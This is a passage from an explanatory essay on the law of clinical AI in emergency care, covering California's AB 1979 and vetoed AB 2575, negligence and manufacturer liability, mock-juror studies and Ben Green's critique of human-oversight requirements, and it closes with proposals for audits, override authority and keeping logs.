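Section 92.210 makes the hospital responsible, whereas HB5115 would have relied on the proprietor's bias reports. It doesn't require the hospital to prove that a tool is accurate, and "reasonable efforts" leaves room for argument about how much testing a small hospital must do. The section also offers little help in a case like Hart's, unless the protocol puts disabled patients at a disadvantage more generally.

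### State laws on clinicians' judgment

States have been more active. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care introduced in 2026. By the middle of the year, governors in 20 states had signed 29 of them. Few of the new laws cover cases where a nurse or physician disagrees with the software.

| Measure | Status | Effect on clinicians |
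|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 | Enacted, effective January 1, 2027 | Providers must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment |
| California SB 503 | Enacted, effective January 1, 2027 | Developers must document risks of bias, and providers must monitor for it |
| Washington HB 2155 | Enacted | Only licensed humans may use nursing titles |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Would have barred retaliation for overriding or following software |
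| Illinois HB4804 | Proposed, stalled in committee | Would require nurses to review AI output and protect them when they refuse a tool |

AB 1979 is the most relevant of the enacted laws. Its definition of clinical decision support includes AI that aids decisions about the "timing of care", which should cover triage. The law also bars hospitals from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that require a license, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

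Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes an April version that would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software and that a professional used independent judgment when approving one. By July, the board was describing a duty to take reasonable steps so that professionals retain the ability to use their judgment. A hospital where a nurse approved every suggestion without thinking would have broken the law under the April wording, but it may now comply if she was able to disagree.

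The narrower wording won over some opponents. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports, citing the Mercury News, that California's hospital and medical associations both became neutral. It adds that it is unclear whether the law prohibits anything hospitals now do, and that spokespeople for the bill's author and the nurses' union gave no examples.

AB 1979 also lacks a rule against punishing a clinician who overrides the software. AB 2575 would have added one, along with a right to complain to the state's labor commissioner. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He considered it impractical to protect workers only from retaliation based "solely" on their response to the software, and he objected that the labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical care.

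Both criticisms have some force. If a hospital had disciplined Hart, it could have cited his argument with the charge nurse rather than his refusal to follow the alert. Somebody would also have had to decide whether withholding the fluids was medically sound. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) records a further concern that an early version of the bill might shield employees from any professional accountability. Legislators then added that workers still had to meet the standard of care. A future bill could keep that wording, drop "solely", and have clinicians judge the medical question.

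Some laws add to clinicians' duties without giving them more authority. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, but does not require hospitals to give them time to do so. Washington's HB 2155 stops automated triage tools from presenting themselves as nurses (Nodell, 2026, *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*), but gives nurses no new right to overrule them.

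### When a clinician is negligent

A patient who sues for negligence generally must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard expected of a reasonable professional, and caused an injury by doing so. The same test applies when the clinician uses software, although the software can affect what a reasonable professional would have known.

Suppose a triage tool suggests level 4 for a man who is grey and sweating. The nurse accepts it, and he has a cardiac arrest in the waiting room. She is unlikely to escape liability by saying she followed the software, because a careful nurse would have noticed how ill he looked. Her position would be much stronger if he had looked well, his vital signs had been normal, and nothing had suggested the tool was wrong.

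Suppose the tool correctly suggests level 2 and the nurse downgrades the patient to level 3 because the department is full. The log will show that she rejected a correct warning. She is not automatically negligent, since reasonable professionals can disagree with a tool that is often wrong. But a lack of beds does not make a patient less ill, so she would have trouble justifying the lower level.

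In both cases the patient must also prove that the mistake affected the outcome, so there may be no claim if an hour's delay made no difference. Some states give emergency clinicians extra protection. Texas, for example, generally requires patients to prove willful and wanton negligence for emergency care in a hospital, which is much harder than proving ordinary carelessness.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm standard care. A physician who follows the standard approach is usually safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. This protects patients from strange advice but also removes much of the benefit of software that is better than current practice. The incentive could change if using such software becomes standard, because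 a physician who ignored it would then be departing from standard care.

### The hospital and the manufacturer

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own failures, a principle that comes partly from an Illinois emergency case, *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old with a broken leg lost part of the leg after a physician applied a cast badly. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, holding that the jury could find that nurses had not checked the leg's circulation often enough and that the hospital had not required a consultation or reviewed the treatment.

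A patient could make a similar argument about software, claiming that the hospital bought a tool without testing it, ignored reports of errors, or told nurses to follow every alert. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had died, her family could have blamed the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction as well as Hart. Following an instruction would not necessarily have protected him, because nurses have their own duty to the patient.

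Claims against a manufacturer usually allege a defective design or inadequate warnings, and they are harder to win when a clinician makes the final decision. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn by warning the physician rather than the patient. It may also argue that the clinician's failure to catch the error was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the defect and the injury. Federal law can also block claims over some medical devices, as it did in *Riegel v. Medtronic*.

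California already prevents defendants from arguing that AI caused harm autonomously. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) shows that the vetoed bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from citing a clinician's failure to override the AI as a superseding cause. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported the bill partly because it would keep companies from scapegoating workers. A worker could still have been liable for her own negligence, but the company could not have used that negligence to escape liability entirely.

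The EU has adopted a similar rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. A patient injured by defective triage software could therefore recover damages from its maker even if a nurse should have noticed the error. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective.

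### Mock jurors and decided cases

Experiments suggest that rejecting an AI's advice can be legally risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged physicians more favorably for accepting a recommendation for standard care, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not give physicians similar protection.

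In a later experiment closer to emergency work, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). The groups differed only in what they were told about the AI.

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
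| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and jurors learned how often its flags were false | 49% |

The six-point difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, so agreement with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist. Disagreement with the AI hurt the radiologist's defense unless jurors knew about the false alarms. A sepsis alert that is right one time in seven would create the same problem. The patient's lawyer can show the jury one correct alert that a physician dismissed, and the jury will not know about the six false ones unless the defense produces the records. A hospital that keeps good records of a tool's errors therefore also protects its staff from unfair blame.

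Mock jurors read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts, but fear of liability can affect clinicians even if it is exaggerated. They would probably accept more alerts and assign more urgent triage levels, because an unnecessary scan seldom leads to a lawsuit.

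Courts have given little guidance so far. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) identifies 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, many of them about older kinds of program. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), physicians believed they had ordered continuous oxygen monitoring after an operation, but the ordering software scheduled it differently, and the patient suffered brain damage. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company after a lower court rejected it. The case concerned the design of an ordering screen rather than a prediction, but it suggests that a physician's involvement does not always end a manufacturer's liability.

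No US court seems to have ruled, in a reported decision, on who is liable when a triage model or sepsis alert misleads emergency staff. Settlements are often confidential, so the absence of decisions does not mean there have been no injuries.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, doubts that laws requiring human oversight protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, which took three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others, much like AB 1979, require that a person keep discretion over the decision. A third group requires the person's involvement to be meaningful.

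He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and may add biases of their own. He also argues that requiring oversight anyway makes matters worse, because it reassures officials that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and leaves the person who works with it to take the blame. The agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it face less scrutiny.

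Suppose a hospital committee learns that a triage tool often underrates the urgency of older patients' conditions, but approves it because a nurse confirms every rating. The nurse has four minutes per patient and does not know about the problem. When an older man dies in the waiting room, the record shows that she accepted the tool's low-urgency rating. The committee relied on her review as a safeguard without checking whether it worked, and she is now responsible for a fault the committee already knew about.

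The experiments on wrong advice support Green's first step, especially for errors of omission. The best evidence against it is that some nurses using TriageGO did better than the tool alone. Green studied government algorithms, such as those that inform bail or benefits decisions, where officials may have less information than a nurse who can see the patient. Human review probably deserves more trust for a visibly sick patient than for one whose illness neither the nurse nor the software can detect.

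Green proposes that a government agency justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and that the public be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. He does not want governments to remove people and let algorithms decide alone.

### What would make oversight work

Before launching a tool, a hospital could meet Green's demand for evidence by running the simulated triage experiment proposed earlier. Suppose the tool would underrate 100 seriously ill patients a year and its vendor assumes that nurses will catch 90 of these errors. If nurses catch only 45% in a realistic simulation, the hospital should expect them to miss 55 dangerous errors a year rather than 10. It could then choose a safer threshold, change the display, or not buy the tool. The simulation should include interruptions and a full waiting room, because nurses would probably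 catch more errors in a quiet classroom than they would at work.

Staff also need authority that does not depend on who is nearby. A hospital could let any nurse pause a treatment triggered by an alert if the nurse immediately calls a physician, who must respond within a few minutes. The time limit is important because a mistaken pause would delay treatment the patient needs. Under such a rule, Hart could have withheld the fluids and obtained a decision without winning an argument with the charge nurse.

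Protection from retaliation should cover reasonable decisions to follow the algorithm as well as reasonable decisions to override it. Nurses will override too often if managers punish them only for accepting bad advice, and will stop objecting if managers punish them only for overriding. Clinicians who know emergency care should review disputed decisions, which would answer one of Newsom's objections to AB 2575.

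Staff can oversee these algorithms only if they have time to check the output. If a proper check adds one minute per patient, a department that sees 200 patients a day needs another three hours and 20 minutes of nursing time each day. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, so they may be reluctant to give staff time for checks. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. In his view, this pulled nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

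UCHealth in Colorado moved some of this work away from the bedside. The Colorado Sun (2023) describes a center where intensive care nurses receive sepsis alerts around the clock and can check a patient's chart before anyone interrupts the bedside staff. But each nurse may watch as many as 500 patients, and might miss a catheter that isn't in the chart but that someone in the room would see at once.

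Hospitals should audit the suggestions that clinicians accept as well as those they override. An audit of overrides alone would miss the patients whose urgency the nurse and the tool both underestimated. Reviewers could take random samples of both kinds of decision and compare them with the patients' condition on arrival. They should also record how many patients the nurse was responsible for, so that the hospital can distinguish poor judgment from an excessive workload.

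Hospitals should keep a system's logs for as long as they may be needed as evidence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to keep the logs for at least six months, but patients often have years to bring a claim. A hospital that deletes the logs after six months may be unable to show what the software recommended or how often it was wrong, and the clearest remaining evidence may be the clinician's signature.
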